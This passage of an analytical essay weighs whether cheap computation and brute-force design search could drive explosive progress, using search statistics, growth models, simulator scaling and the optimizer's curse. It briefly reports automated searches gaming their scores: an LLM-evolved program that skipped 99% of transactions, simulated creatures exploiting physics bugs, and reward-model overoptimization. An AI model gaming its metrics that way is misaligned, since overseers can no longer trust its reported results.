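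Cannon (2011) gives a better reply in *The Singularity Doesn't Need Paul Allen to Understand*. Scanning lets people model and simulate systems they do not understand, so they may not have to wait for a theory of the brain. AI developers made great progress without a detailed scan or theory. They trained neural networks on large amounts of data, and by 2026 even a skeptic like Reed wrote of "superb coding agents". Allen and Greaves had listed building something from scratch as a possibility, but the brake was a poor guide to how hard that would be.

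### Harder problems and slow steps

The evidence for a slowdown looks more convincing in medicine. In the 1950s, American regulators approved more than forty new drugs for every billion dollars of research spending, adjusted for inflation. By the 2000s they approved fewer than one. Thorstad (2024) uses these figures in *Against the singularity hypothesis* to argue that good ideas get harder to find. He compares research to fishing in a pond without putting anything back. The first fish are easy to catch, but the rest are deeper and warier.

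Thorstad, a philosopher, argues against an intelligence explosion, but most of his reasons apply equally to design search. The fishing argument applies because a machine that takes over from a human researcher will also find that the easy discoveries have already been made. He grants that machines would have one advantage, since they can hold far more knowledge than a person has time to learn.

He also argues that the slowest steps in a process limit its speed. If a company spends nine months simulating a new engine and one month building and testing it, instant simulation would cut the project from ten months to one, but more computation would not shorten it further.

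Physical limits are another obstacle. Thorstad points out that the smallest transistors are only about ten times as wide as an atom. He adds that improvements in hardware do not bring equal improvements in what computers can do. The number of transistors on the best chips grew about 33 million times between 1972 and 2022, but hardly anyone would say computers became 33 million times more intelligent. He therefore thinks anyone who predicts sustained acceleration needs very strong evidence.

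Walsh describes an extreme case of diminishing returns. If each improvement to a system is half as large as the one before, the system can improve forever but never more than double its ability.

The fishing argument shows that progress gets harder, but whether progress slows depends on how fast effort grows. Thorstad himself notes that some models that predict an explosion already assume ideas get harder to find. He also cites an estimate that semiconductor research became 18 times less productive between 1971 and 2014. Moore's law continued because companies added enough money and researchers to offset the decline.

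Cheap computation could increase the effort by far more than 18 times. If a field got 18 times harder with every 43 years' worth of progress, as chips did, and the effort going into it suddenly grew a trillionfold, progress would be extremely fast at first and would slow as the problems got harder. By the time it returned to its old speed, the field would have made about 410 years' worth of progress. This assumes that computers can do everything researchers do, which brute-force search can't, and physical limits would probably stop progress much earlier. Still, the example shows that self-limiting progress could be dramatic before it slowed.

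### Contact with the world

In *The Goodhart Singularity*, Reed accepts that AI systems working inside a data center may soon do all AI research, but denies that they would quickly become superhuman at everything else. The title refers to Goodhart's law, which holds that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Reed expects such systems to keep improving on their own tests while only appearing to approach superintelligence.

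Reed reasons that getting good at most things requires practice on real problems, which come only from slow contact with the world. For most tasks, AI companies have plenty of descriptions and advice but no record of anyone doing the task. He compares this to training a chess program on commentary instead of games. A system that learns more from each example would not help where there are no examples. Software is his main exception, because programmers leave behind the work itself as text.

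Reed doubts that simulation can fill the gap, partly because a machine can't tell whether it is improving at a task if it has no access to the real thing. Even in software, he notes, the people who maintain programs would reject nearly half of the solutions automatic graders accept on SWE-Bench, a well-known coding test. He also draws on the economist Friedrich Hayek to argue that some of the information a designer needs, such as what customers will prefer, does not exist until they have the chance to choose.

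This is a serious problem for simulated design search, which depends on having the right objective. Reed's example is drones for Ukraine. He thinks AI could already help people design better ones, but doubts that even a much later system could do the whole job without feedback from soldiers at the front and from the crashes of its first prototypes. A search program can optimize range, weight and cost, but may have no information showing that soldiers care more about how quickly they can repair a drone in the dark.

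The natural objection is that a capable machine could learn on the job, outside the data center. Reed replies that its designers would need a varied set of real problems to find out which ways of learning work. But Yudkowsky and Soares would presumably say that a fast thinker could learn a lot from a few such problems. Gathering real-world experience also need not be slow in every respect, because a company can put a million copies of a system to work at once. Reed admits that an AI company could build its own factories to collect data, though he expects this to be slow and expensive.

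Reed's argument is also weaker for physics than for markets. An antenna's signal does not depend on anyone's preferences, and the equations that predict it have been known for more than a century. If Drexler is right that known laws are enough to design a great many products, machines could make a lot of progress with those laws before running short of real problems. Reed calls some of his claims "bombastic", says his claim about missing data is partly a guess, and does not expect the world to look remotely normal in fifty years.

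### Where the predictions differ

Suppose the price of computation fell a thousandfold in one year. Both sides could expect a wave of better designs, so the wave alone would not settle the argument. If understanding sets the pace, the growth rate should fall back towards its old level once engineers have used up the easy gains, whereas on the explosive view it should keep rising.

The two sides also disagree about what would start the next wave. Evenson and Kislev's model implies that it would follow a scientific discovery or a new technique, as it did in Barbados in 1929, and that faster computers would add little to an old search. Defenders of brute force expect extra candidates to be enough in most fields. Skeptics expect progress to stay uneven, with rapid gains in fields such as antenna design, where known equations score designs reliably, and much slower gains in fields such as dementia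 treatment.

An explosion could still happen even if the skeptics are right about all of this, because the understanding might come from machines. If machines could form and test theories much faster than scientists do, understanding would still set the pace, but the pace could keep rising. The skeptics' case would then depend on whether slow experiments and harder problems would hold the machines back too.

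## How much better designs get as more are tried

The reviewer who complained about Skunkworks wanted to know what a search through a million rocket engines would produce. Nobody knows for real engines, but the answer is easy to work out for a program that picks designs at random and keeps the best, and it depends almost entirely on how rare very good designs are.

### The best of *N* random designs

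Let T(x) be the chance that a random design scores above x. If a program tries N designs independently, the chance that none of them scores above x is

(1 − T(x))ᴺ

The best design in a search of N designs usually scores near the level that one design in N beats, where T(x) = 1/N. For any large N, the chance that the best design falls short of this score is about 37%. It has an under 1% chance of falling short of the score that five designs in N beat, and about a 1% chance of passing the score that only one design in 100N beats. *Recipes and Economic Growth* (Jones 2022) proves a version of this result for any continuous distribution of quality.

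To estimate the best of N designs, then, solve T(x) = 1/N:

- In an exponential distribution, T(x) = e^(−x/s), where x is the margin over the worst possible design and s is the average margin. The solution is x = s ln N, so each tenfold increase in trials adds the same amount.
- In a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, T(x) shrinks roughly as e^(−x²/2), with x in standard deviations above the average. The solution is about √(2 ln N), so each tenfold increase adds less than the one before.
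- In a power-law distribution, T(x) = (c/x)^β, where c is the lowest possible score and a smaller β makes outstanding designs more common. The solution is x = c × N^(1/β), so each tenfold increase multiplies the best score by the same factor.

Suppose that designs average 100 points with a standard deviation of 20, whichever distribution they follow. This fixes β at about 6.1, and the one-in-N scores are:

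| Designs tried | Normal | Exponential | Power law |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 162 | 218 | 260 |
| 1 million | 195 | 356 | 805 |
| 1 billion | 220 | 494 | 2,500 |
| 1 trillion | 241 | 633 | 7,760 |

Trying a million engines instead of a thousand would make the best one 21% better in the normal case, 63% better in the exponential case, and about three times as good in the power-law case. It is hard to tell which case applies to rocket engines, because the three differ most in designs so rare that nobody has seen one.

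Physical limits can make the returns worse than any of these. If antenna efficiencies were spread evenly from zero to 100%, the best of a thousand random designs would already be within about 0.1 percentage points of the limit.

The distribution of design quality affects how much each record adds, but not the expected number of records. Each of the first N designs is equally likely to be the best, so the chance that the latest one sets a record is 1/N. The expected number of records in a trillion trials is therefore the sum 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on up to one trillionth, or about 28. Only about seven of those would come after the first billion trials.

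All of this assumes the simulator scores every design correctly. If it makes errors, the top-scoring design tends to be worse than its score, an effect statisticians call the *optimizer's curse*.

### Twelve more choices

Exhaustive search quickly becomes hopeless, as it did for the 12-coordinate antenna. If a design consists of separate choices, such as the width of a pipe or the angle of a nozzle, with ten possible values each, a trillionfold increase in computing power lets the search cover twelve more choices. A computer that could test every combination of 20 choices could test only one in 10⁸⁰ of the designs for an engine with 100 choices.

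A search can find a good design without covering the whole space, though, and how well it does depends on how the choices combine. Suppose each of the hundred choices adds between 0 and 9 points to the score, regardless of the others. Random designs would average 450 points, and the best of a trillion would score about 650. The perfect design would score 900, and a program that varied one choice at a time could find it in 901 trials.

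Real machines are harder to design than this example because their parts interact. A bigger pump might help an engine only if the pipes are wider too. But engineers often know which parts they can change separately, and in the example that knowledge helps far more than a trillion trials.

### From better designs to economic growth

Evenson and Kislev modeled sugarcane breeding as draws from an exponential distribution, so each tenfold increase in the number of seedlings added the same number of tonnes to the expected best yield. Later economists asked how a search like this could produce steady percentage growth instead.

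In *Research, Patenting, and Technological Change*, Kortum (1997) modeled researchers as sampling possible production techniques, with industry using the best one found so far. He assumed that the productivity of these techniques follows a power law with tail exponent β. If the total number of samples grows by 6% a year and β is 3, productivity grows by 6/3 = 2% a year. Breakthroughs get harder to find as techniques improve, but each one raises productivity in proportion to its current level. Kortum used this to explain why the number of patents had stayed roughly constant for forty years while the number of researchers rose sharply.

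In *Recombinant Growth*, Weitzman (1998) noted that new ideas often combine old ones, much as plant breeders cross existing varieties. The number of possible combinations grows so fast that nobody could run out of them. He concluded that the ultimate limit on growth is people's ability to turn promising combinations into something usable. A fast and accurate simulator would loosen this limit by sorting the good combinations from the bad, though someone would still have to build the good ones.

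Jones combined the two ideas. If researchers can include or leave out each of N known ingredients, there are 2ᴺ possible recipes, so forty ingredients make about a trillion. If the quality of recipes follows an exponential distribution, the best one improves with ln(2ᴺ), which is 0.69 × N. When the number of ingredients grows by 2% a year and researchers evaluate every recipe, the best recipe also improves by 2% a year. Thin-tailed distributions, in which outstanding recipes are extremely rare, can therefore produce steady growth.

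How much designs improve as more are tried depends on the tail of the distribution of design quality. In the table below, the Gompertz distribution has an even thinner tail than the normal distribution, and a lognormal quantity is one whose logarithm is normally distributed.

| Distribution of quality | If the number of trials grows by a steady percentage | If the number of ingredients grows by a steady percentage and people try every recipe |
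|---|---|---|
| Gompertz | Growth rate falls | Growth rate falls |
| Normal | Growth rate falls | Steady growth |
| Exponential | Growth rate falls | Steady growth |
| Lognormal | Growth rate falls | Explosive growth |
| Power law | Steady growth | Explosive growth |

An explosion is therefore possible in principle, but only if excellent designs are fairly common and the number of trials grows at an extraordinary rate. If the quality of designs follows an exponential distribution, even steady growth would take an enormous amount of search. To make the best recipe twice as good, researchers would have to go from 40 ingredients to 80, which raises the number of recipes from a trillion to a trillion trillion. The next doubling would take 160 ingredients and about 10⁴⁸ recipes. If the world could already evaluate a trillion recipes, a trillionfold increase in computing power would yield one doubling,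 which an economy growing at 2% a year achieves in 35 years anyway.

Jones argues that patent records fit thin tails better than a power law. American inventors received about 40,000 patents in each of 1915, 1950 and 1985, as Kortum's model predicts. But in 2019 they received 186,000, and foreign inventors received even more from the US patent office. If patents still represented improvements as large as before, economic growth should have sped up about eightfold, and it clearly didn't. Changes in patent law explain part of the rise, but a measure that picks out breakthrough patents by analysing their text also rose more than twentyfold over the twentieth century, although it was fairly flat from 1950 to 1980. The patent records are moderately good evidence that individual ideas are mostly small improvements, which counts against brute force.

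It also seems impossible for researchers to evaluate 2ᴺ recipes. The economist George Akerlof is said to have asked whether most combinations aren't "like chicken ice cream". Jones replies that people can reject such ideas almost instantly, as chess grandmasters ignore most of the possible moves. But grandmasters can do this only because they have spent years learning which moves are bad. A program without that kind of knowledge would have to test the bad combinations too.

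### What more computing power has bought

*The Importance of (Exponentially More) Computing Power* (Thompson, Ge and Manso, 2022) compares performance with computing power in five fields. It uses records of chess and Go programs, temperature forecasts by the US weather agency NOAA, entries in a protein-folding contest, and exploratory offshore wells drilled by BP.

| Field | Gain from ten times more computing power | Variation that computing power explains | Data points |
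|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 242 Elo points | 88% | 31 |
| Go | 246 Elo points | 49% | 104 |
| Three-day weather forecasts | Error falls by 0.33°F | 94% | 22 |
| Protein folding | 6.7 points out of 100 | 87% | 5 |
| Oil exploration | Success rate rises by 43 percentage points | 85% | 33 |

In each field, computing power had to grow exponentially to produce roughly linear gains. In weather forecasting, NOAA's computing power grew nearly a trillionfold between 1956 and 2017. The average error in three-day forecasts fell from 5.8°F in 1972 to 3.0°F in 2017, which is a valuable improvement but not an explosive one. Returns will have to get worse, because at the same rate another trillionfold increase would reduce the error by 4°F, more than the 3.0°F that remains.

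The protein and oil figures are weak. Only five of about 200 protein-folding papers gave enough information to estimate the computing power used, and BP was the only one of four oil companies whose data were good enough to use. The BP figure also comes after subtracting a steep downward trend that arose because the easiest oil was already gone.

Algorithms and computers also improved over the same decades, so their effects are hard to separate, but better algorithms can clearly replace a great deal of hardware. Thompson and colleagues cite an estimate that a modern chess program running on an ordinary 1994 computer would have matched Garry Kasparov, the world champion whom Deep Blue beat in 1997 with vastly more computing power.

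Whether the gains are linear also depends on the unit of measurement. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so each 400 points of lead multiplies a player's odds of winning by ten, and a 242-point lead gives odds of about 4 to 1. If each tenfold increase in computing power added 242 points, a trillionfold increase would make the stronger program about an 18-million-to-one favorite against the original. These gains are linear in Elo points but follow a power law in the odds of winning.

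### Newer measurements

Researchers can easily measure returns to search with language models, because a model can attempt the same problem thousands of times while a program checks the answers. According to *A Survey of Test-Time Compute* (2025), performance rises roughly with the logarithm of the number of attempts, though no single law fits every method.

In September 2026, Oved, Pony and colleagues (2026), in *Evolution or Illusion?*, published unusually direct measurements for systems in which a language model repeatedly edits computer programs and keeps the good ones. They ran each system 40 times on five tasks and compared the expected result of one run with the best of all 40. For a system called EvoX, the best of 40 was better by:

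- 0.01% on scheduling work for a language model's servers
- 0.8% on packing 26 circles into a square
- 3% on scheduling database transactions
- 19% on the Heilbronn problem, which involves spreading points out inside a triangle so that no three of them form a very small triangle
- 53% on finding cheap routes for copying data between cloud computing centers

Multiplying the effort by the same factor barely helped on one task and helped a lot on another. Another system appeared to achieve a gain of more than fourfold on the transaction task, but its winning program had skipped 99 of every 100 transactions.

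In a follow-up paper, *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (2026), Oved, Pony and colleagues had a model write up to 8,000 programs for each task without seeing its earlier attempts. The last doubling of attempts improved the best result by 3.63% for the cloud routes, the largest gain on any task, and not at all for circle packing. Even if every further doubling added 3.63%, a trillionfold increase in attempts would make the best result only about four times better.

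### Hard problems and small advantages

The technologist and science fiction writer Ramez Naam used a related argument against a singularity. Computing power per dollar is trillions of times greater than when computational chemistry began in the 1950s, yet simulating molecules is still difficult. Naam wrote that "most real-world problems don't scale linearly." If the work needed grows with the square of a problem's size, a trillion times more computation can handle problems a million times larger. If the work doubles with every added part, the same increase allows only 40 more parts.

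Naam applied this to machines that design other machines. Suppose that designing a mind takes work proportional to the square of its intelligence. A machine twice as intelligent as the team that built it could do twice the work, so it could design a machine only √2, or about 1.4, times as intelligent as the team. That is about 70% of the first machine's intelligence, and the next machine would do no better.

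Gwern Branwen, an independent writer, replied in *Complexity no Bar to AI* that the machine could do better than 70% simply by copying itself. Naam also assumes that the machine never gets more computers. Under the same law, it could keep improving if it kept acquiring hardware, although each step would take more hardware than the last.

Branwen's main objection is that the mathematics of hard problems usually describes finding a perfect answer in the worst case, but people rarely need to solve the worst case or find a perfect answer. The travelling salesman problem, for example, is to find the shortest route through a set of cities. The number of possible routes is astronomical, yet by 2007 researchers had found a route through 1,904,711 cities that was at most 0.0474% longer than the shortest possible one. The theory also leaves out constant factors, such as how efficiently a program is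 written, which can make one system thousands of times faster than another on the same problem.

This is strong evidence against the claim that exponential difficulty makes good designs unreachable. It gives less support to brute-force search, because the people who found that tour had spent decades studying the structure of the problem. A program that generated random routes through two million cities would never find one nearly as short.

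Branwen also argues that small advantages can have large consequences. A horse can win a race by a fraction of a second. Based on Elo ratings, the 2016 chess program Komodo would be expected to score about 94% of the points against Magnus Carlsen at his peak. A player with a 94% chance of winning each game has a 99.8% chance of winning a five-game match.

In a competition, though, one side's gain is largely the other's loss. A slightly faster horse wins the whole prize without making horses much faster. A company whose engines were 2% better might put its rivals out of business, but its customers' engines would be only 2% better.

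The argument works better where a small improvement gets past a threshold. Reaching orbit takes a change in speed of about 9.4 kilometres per second, including losses. If a single-stage rocket's exhaust leaves at 3.5 kilometres per second, about 6.8% of the launch mass can reach orbit. If the tanks and engines account for 5% of the launch mass, that leaves 1.8% for the cargo that customers pay to launch. With exhaust 5% faster, 7.7% would reach orbit and the cargo share would rise to 2.7%, an increase of about 50%. Engineers can't expect this everywhere, but logarithmic returns in a simulator's score don't rule out large practical gains.

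### Searching with a guide

The formulas for random search apply only when every trial is an independent draw from the same distribution, and guided search changes the distribution. Suppose scores follow a bell curve and a guide proposes designs that average three standard deviations better than random ones, with the same spread. The best of a thousand guided designs would then be about as good as the best of nearly two billion random ones. But further trials would bring the same diminishing returns, unless the guide kept getting better.

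Sakana AI, a Japanese company, tested its guided system, ShinkaEvolve, on the well-known problem of fitting 26 circles of any size into a square to maximize the sum of their radii (Lange, Imajuku and Cetin, 2025, *ShinkaEvolve*). Earlier systems typically needed thousands of trials on problems like this. ShinkaEvolve needed only 150 to beat the solution found by AlphaEvolve, a similar system from Google DeepMind.

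The system keeps an archive of programs that pack circles. At each step it picks one, favoring programs that score well and that it has not modified many times. A language model then edits the program, rewrites it, or combines it with another. If the new program looks too similar to one in the archive, a second model judges whether it is different enough to be worth running. The system also learns which language models suggest the biggest improvements, and it regularly summarizes what has worked to inform later proposals.

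The figure of 150 is a little misleading, because each trial tests a program that does a lot of searching itself. The winning program starts with circles in a spiral, improves their positions by gradient-based search, and moves them randomly when it gets stuck. A single trial could therefore test a very large number of arrangements.

Rival developers also had trouble reproducing the result. *LoongFlow* (2025) reports tests with a different language model, in which the LoongFlow system took an average of 258 trials to get within 1% of the target score. OpenEvolve, an open-source system similar to AlphaEvolve, came that close in one of three runs, after 783 trials. ShinkaEvolve failed in all three runs, which lasted between 300 and 469 trials.

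Counting trials also leaves out how much text the language model processes in each one. In an evolutionary system, the prompt for each new program includes several old ones. Oved and colleagues found that one evolutionary trial used nearly six times as much text as requesting a program from scratch. When both methods used the same total amount of text, evolution did better by 5% or less in 12 of 15 comparisons. It did better by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where improving an already good program kept producing gains. These margins may understate evolution's advantage, because the evolutionary runs were still improving when the comparison ended.

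Simpler methods have set records. Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026), in *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, kept only the best program so far and repeatedly asked a fairly small language model to improve it. After about 7,200 attempts, which took less than five hours on eight graphics chips, they set a new published record for the 26 circles. *LLM-Guided Program Evolution for Circle Packing* (2026) used a single script that made one request to a language model per step, and broke ten other circle-packing records for $28.

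The new 26-circle record differs from the old one in the ninth significant digit. Guidance got these systems to the plateau in design quality quickly and with little compute, but it didn't raise the plateau.

### Whether the guidance is understanding

Even asking a language model to write a program from scratch is much more guided than blind search. Random characters would almost never form code that runs, let alone code that packs circles. Most of the guidance is already in the language model when the search begins, which explains why evolutionary search often adds so little.

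The model's guesses are good on many problems it was not trained on, so they count as understanding in the broad sense used here. That understanding is mostly knowledge people already had. The tricks in ShinkaEvolve's winning program, such as gradient-based search, are standard methods that any language model's training data would have included, in textbooks and other people's code.

People also guide the search through their instructions. ShinkaEvolve's standard instructions for circle packing include expert hints, such as putting larger circles in the middle and smaller ones at the edges. In *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution*, Gideoni, Risi and Gal (2026) ran the system three times with the hints and three times with hardly any. It matched its published result in all three runs with the hints, but in only one of the other three. These are small samples, and Beck and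 colleagues found that their own method did just as well on this problem without such help. On another problem, removing the starting program made Beck and colleagues' results substantially worse.

Gideoni and colleagues found a much larger effect when they changed the problem itself. One of their tasks was to lower a mathematical bound that had stood at 0.3523. AlphaEvolve, ShinkaEvolve and two very simple methods all lowered it only to 0.3521. Gideoni and colleagues then rewrote the problem so that the search covered a broader class of functions and was easier to optimize. With the same $20 budget, ShinkaEvolve and both simple methods reached 0.3482, a gain about twenty times as large as the search had made on the original problem.

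Evenson and Kislev described the same pattern in sugarcane. Search quickly exhausted the improvements possible under the old formulation, and a new idea made further improvements possible. People came up with the idea in this case, but a more capable model could presumably have proposed it, and machines would then have supplied both the search and the understanding.

For progress to keep accelerating, the guide would have to get steadily better at proposing designs by learning from its own searches. The evidence on this is mixed. Beck and colleagues adjusted a language model during the search to favor whatever had scored well. Its average program improved, but its best one got worse, apparently because the model learned to make safe proposals instead of unusual ones. However, TTT-Discover, a system that trains its model as it searches, did better than their method on a problem posed by the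 mathematician Paul Erdős, though with a model five times as large.

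## Whether simulators can be trusted where the search leads

If a search finds an engine that performs 50% better in simulation than any before it, engineers have to find out whether the engine is really that good or the simulator is wrong. Cheap computation would help by allowing more detailed simulators. How much it would help depends on how much computation the extra detail requires and whether the simulator's errors come from a lack of detail.

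### What a million times more computation buys

Earthquake simulators divide the ground into a three-dimensional grid and calculate how waves pass from point to point. *Large-Scale 3D Ground-Motion Synthesis with Physics-Inspired Latent Operator Flow Matching* (2026) reports that the computation needed rises with the fourth power of the grid's fineness. The same scaling applies to simulating the rocket engines in Skunkworks, and it means that a million times more computation makes the grid about 32 times finer.

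Turbulence is harder. Engineers describe a flow by its *Reynolds number*, which is its speed times its size, divided by the fluid's viscosity. The higher the number, the smaller the smallest swirls are compared with the largest. A *direct numerical simulation* uses no approximate formulas for the swirls, so its grid has to capture even the smallest. The standard estimates appear in a paper by Trias, Alsalti-Baldellou and Oliva (2025), *On the Reynolds-number scaling of Poisson solver complexity*. For a Reynolds number Re, the grid needs about Re^(3/4) points in each direction, and the number of time steps can rise just as fast. The total work is then

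(Re^(3/4))³ × Re^(3/4) = Re³

With a million times more computation, a simulator can reach a Reynolds number 100 times higher, equivalent to going from a wing 5 centimetres wide to one 5 metres wide at the same speed.

Trias and colleagues also report that the pressure calculation, usually the part of each time step that needs the most computation, takes fewer rounds to converge as the Reynolds number rises. But the cube law may be too optimistic for another reason. Yakhot and Sreenivasan argue in *Anomalous Scaling of Structure Functions and Dynamic Constraints on Turbulence Simulations* that the most violent fluctuations occur at smaller scales than the standard theory allows, and that capturing all of them would require computation that grows as Re⁴.

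Quantum chemistry is harder still. Chemists call one method, CCSD(T), the gold standard for calculating how electrons behave in a molecule. The computation it requires rises with the seventh power of the molecule's size, according to *Accelerating CCSD(T) on Graphical Processing Units (GPUs)* (2025), so a millionfold increase in computing power would take a chemist from 20 atoms to about 144. CCSD(T) is still an approximation, and *Electron Correlation* (2021) describes a more exact method whose computation rises factorially. If simulating *n* electrons took *n*! steps, a millionfold increase in computing power would extend the simulation from 20 electrons to 24.

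Scientists can often reduce the computation by using what they know about the system. *Electron Correlation* also describes close approximations to CCSD(T) that use the fact that electrons mostly affect their neighbours, so the computation grows only in proportion to the molecule's size. For air flowing over a flat surface, Yang and Griffin (2020), in *Grid-point and time-step requirements for direct numerical simulation and large-eddy simulation*, estimate that the computation for direct simulation grows as Re^2.91. If a formula stands in for the swirls closest to the surface, the computation grows only as Re^1.14.

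| Simulation | Cost rises with | Gain from a million times more computation |
|---|---|---|
| Earthquake waves | Fineness⁴ | Grid 32 times finer |
| Turbulence, standard estimate | Re³ | Reynolds number 100 times higher |
| Turbulence, including the most violent fluctuations | Re⁴ | Reynolds number 32 times higher |
| Flow over a surface, with a formula near the surface | Re^1.14 | Reynolds number about 180,000 times higher |
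| CCSD(T) | Size⁷ | Molecule 7 times larger |
| Local approximations to CCSD(T) | Size | Molecule a million times larger |

The shortcuts are a good argument for understanding over computation, but they also make simulators harder to trust. Yakhot and Sreenivasan point out that the traditional formulas for turbulence had adjustable parameters, which often varied from one flow to another. Engineers can set the parameters for a familiar wing by measuring real wings, but a search program is likely to propose wings that nobody has measured.

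Abundant computing power would let engineers drop many of these formulas and calculate directly from the basic equations, which may be its greatest benefit. Yang and Griffin compared direct simulation with a common method that uses formulas only for the smallest swirls. They estimated that if computing power doubled every two years, direct simulation would need about 13 years to handle the flows that the common method handles now. A sudden millionfold increase in computing power equals about 20 doublings, or 40 years of growth at that rate.

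### Errors that computation can't remove

Some of a simulator's error is computational, and it shrinks as the grid gets finer or the approximations get better. The rest is knowledge error, which comes from unknown physics or unmeasured facts and stays the same on any computer.

Earthquake simulators are limited by both computing power and missing data. The simulations in *Large-Scale 3D Ground-Motion Synthesis* set a minimum speed for waves in soft ground, because slower waves are shorter and would need a much finer grid. A faster computer would make that minimum unnecessary. But a simulator also needs a description of the rock underground and of how the fault slips, as *CyberShake Earthquake Fault Rupture Modeling and Ground Motion Simulations* (2024) explains. If nobody has mapped the soft ground under a city, a finer grid won't correct the resulting errors.

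Scientists can use computation to find out how much their ignorance matters. The CyberShake project simulates earthquakes in California, starting from 9,283 possible ruptures and running an average of 84 versions of each, with different starting points and patterns of slip. *Scalable Gaussian Process for Learning Non-Ergodic Ground Motion Model from Physics-Based Simulations* (2026) puts the total at more than 770,000 versions. The spread of the results shows how uncertain the shaking is, but running more simulations won't show which version will happen.

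Designers have an advantage over seismologists because they choose what they simulate. An antenna's designer knows its shape and metal, while seismologists have only partial knowledge of the rock under Los Angeles. The designer still doesn't know exactly how the built antenna will differ from the design or what conditions it will meet. Much more is unknown in some other design problems, such as predicting propellant slosh or the effects of almost any drug.

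The journalist Timothy B. Lee has made this into a general argument against superintelligence. In *Why I'm skeptical simulation can enable superintelligence*, from his newsletter Understanding AI, he argues that accurate simulation takes a lot of real-world data, and he calls gathering it "an essential precondition for creating a realistic simulation."

Lee thinks chess has misled people. In an earlier essay, *Why I'm not afraid of superintelligent AI taking over the world* (2023), he notes that chess has simple, fixed rules and no hidden information, so better algorithms and more computing power can always make a chess program stronger. Inventors, however, know the world only partly. Thomas Edison, for example, tried 1,600 materials while looking for a good light bulb filament. Lee also argues that knowledge, unlike computing power, can't be moved freely from one problem to another, so knowing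 a lot about French literature won't help a machine design rockets.

A reader of Understanding AI objected that the real world has fixed rules too, namely physics. It does, but a chess program also knows where all the pieces are. Another reader expected a superintelligence to run much better simulations than people can, but agreed that it would still need outside data, and thought the real disagreement was about how much better the simulations would get.

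Lee shows that simulators need data, but the amount varies enormously between fields. Physicists did most of the measuring needed for antennas more than a century ago, and a program can now apply the resulting equations to billions of new shapes. Lee's argument is weak in fields like this, where one set of measurements serves almost every design, and much stronger in medicine, where a new drug may act on some part of the body that nobody has studied.

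### The optimizer's curse

The optimizer's curse makes errors more harmful in a search than in an ordinary simulation. The term comes from a 2006 paper by James Smith and Robert Winkler, according to the blog post *The optimizer's curse* (2026).

An online explainer, *Optimizer's curse*, quotes their simplest example. Three options are each worth zero, and someone estimates the value of each with a standard error of one. Each estimate is correct on average, but the highest of the three averages 0.85, so the option with the highest estimate falls short of it by 0.85 on average.

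The disappointment is smaller when the options differ in true value, because luck then has less influence on which one wins. Smith and Winkler (2007) confirmed this in *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, after finding that a simulation error had made some of their original figures wrong.

A design search chooses among far more than three options. Suppose that the true quality of designs follows a bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. Suppose also that the simulator's errors follow a separate bell curve with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of σ. The scores then have a standard deviation of √(1 + σ²), and the expected true quality of any design is

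score / (1 + σ²)

| Designs tried | True quality of the winner, no error | Score and true quality, σ = 0.5 | Score and true quality, σ = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 3.2 | 3.6, really 2.9 | 7.2, really 1.4 |
| 1 million | 4.9 | 5.4, really 4.4 | 10.9, really 2.2 |
| 1 trillion | 7.1 | 8.0, really 6.4 | 15.9, really 3.2 |

With an error of 0.5, the top-scoring design out of a million is a little worse than its score, but nearly as good as the design a perfect simulator would have found. With an error of 2, the top-scoring design is about a fifth as good as its score, and a perfect simulator would typically find one that good in about 40 tries. Even a trillion tries with this error do no better than a thousand with a perfect simulator.

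The source of the error also matters. If a simulator has a computational error of 2 and a separate knowledge error of 0.5, the total is √(2² + 0.5²), or about 2.1. Enough computation would remove the computational error and raise the true quality of the best of a million designs from 2.1 to 4.4. If the two errors were swapped, the total would be the same, but removing the computational error would raise the quality only from 2.1 to 2.2.

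### When more search stops helping

In the table, more search always helps at least a little. That depends on the errors following a bell curve, in which huge errors are extremely rare.

Suppose instead that a simulator scores every design correctly, except for a random one in 100,000 that it gives a score of 10. A search of a thousand designs has a 1% chance of including one of these errors, so it will almost always find an excellent design, with a true quality of about 3.2. A search of a million will include about ten of them, and they will take the top places, so the winner will be no better on average than a design picked at random.

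Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove a general result of this kind. They were studying how companies train language models, where a learned "reward model" scores the outputs, but the mathematics applies to any imperfect score. They write the score as V + X, where V is true quality and X is an independent error, and ask how good an output is on average if it scores at least t. If the error has a heavy tail, and the tail of V is sufficiently lighter, then as t rises

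E[V | V + X ≥ t] → E[V]

A heavy tail is one that shrinks more slowly than any exponential, such as a power law. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, usually only one of them is extreme. A design's simulated score is the sum of its true quality and the simulator's error. If errors are much likelier than quality to be extreme, a very high score almost always comes from a large error, and choosing the highest-scoring designs ends up no better than choosing at random.

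More hopefully, Kwa and colleagues also prove that if the error's tail is light enough and quality has no upper limit, the true quality of the selected outputs rises without limit as the threshold rises. They tested two reward models and found that the scores mostly looked like bell curves, which suggests light-tailed errors. They warn that the assumption of independence probably fails in practice.

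Whether a physics simulator's errors have heavy tails probably depends on what causes them. Small inaccuracies in a material's measured strength should produce light tails, because nobody measures steel as a thousand times stronger than it is. But a bug that lets a design draw energy from nowhere can produce arbitrarily large errors.

### Creatures that moved by exploiting bugs

Searches do find such bugs. For *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (2018), Lehman, Clune and colleagues asked researchers who evolve programs and simulated creatures for stories of surprising results. They received 90 submissions and published 32 anecdotes, including a group about evolution exposing unknown bugs.

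Some simulated creatures swam at impossible speeds by twitching, which made small errors in the simulator add up. Others sank slightly into the floor between time steps and gained free energy when the simulator pushed them out. A program that was supposed to brake aircraft gently as they landed on a carrier applied a force too large for the computer to store. The force registered as zero, so a landing that would have wrecked the aircraft got a perfect score.

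More computation would have allowed shorter time steps, which would have detected the creatures' collision with the floor sooner and stopped them. The aircraft problem came from a programming mistake, which more computation would not have corrected.

Lehman and colleagues describe their collection as "greatest hits", so it can't show how often searches exploit simulator errors. They say researchers usually treat such results as a nuisance, fix the bug and leave the results out of the published paper. The published record therefore probably makes simulators look more reliable than they are. The errors people catch also tend to produce absurd results, such as a creature that swims by twitching, but no one could tell by looking at an alloy that it is 8% weaker than the simulator predicted.

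### A circuit evolved on a real chip

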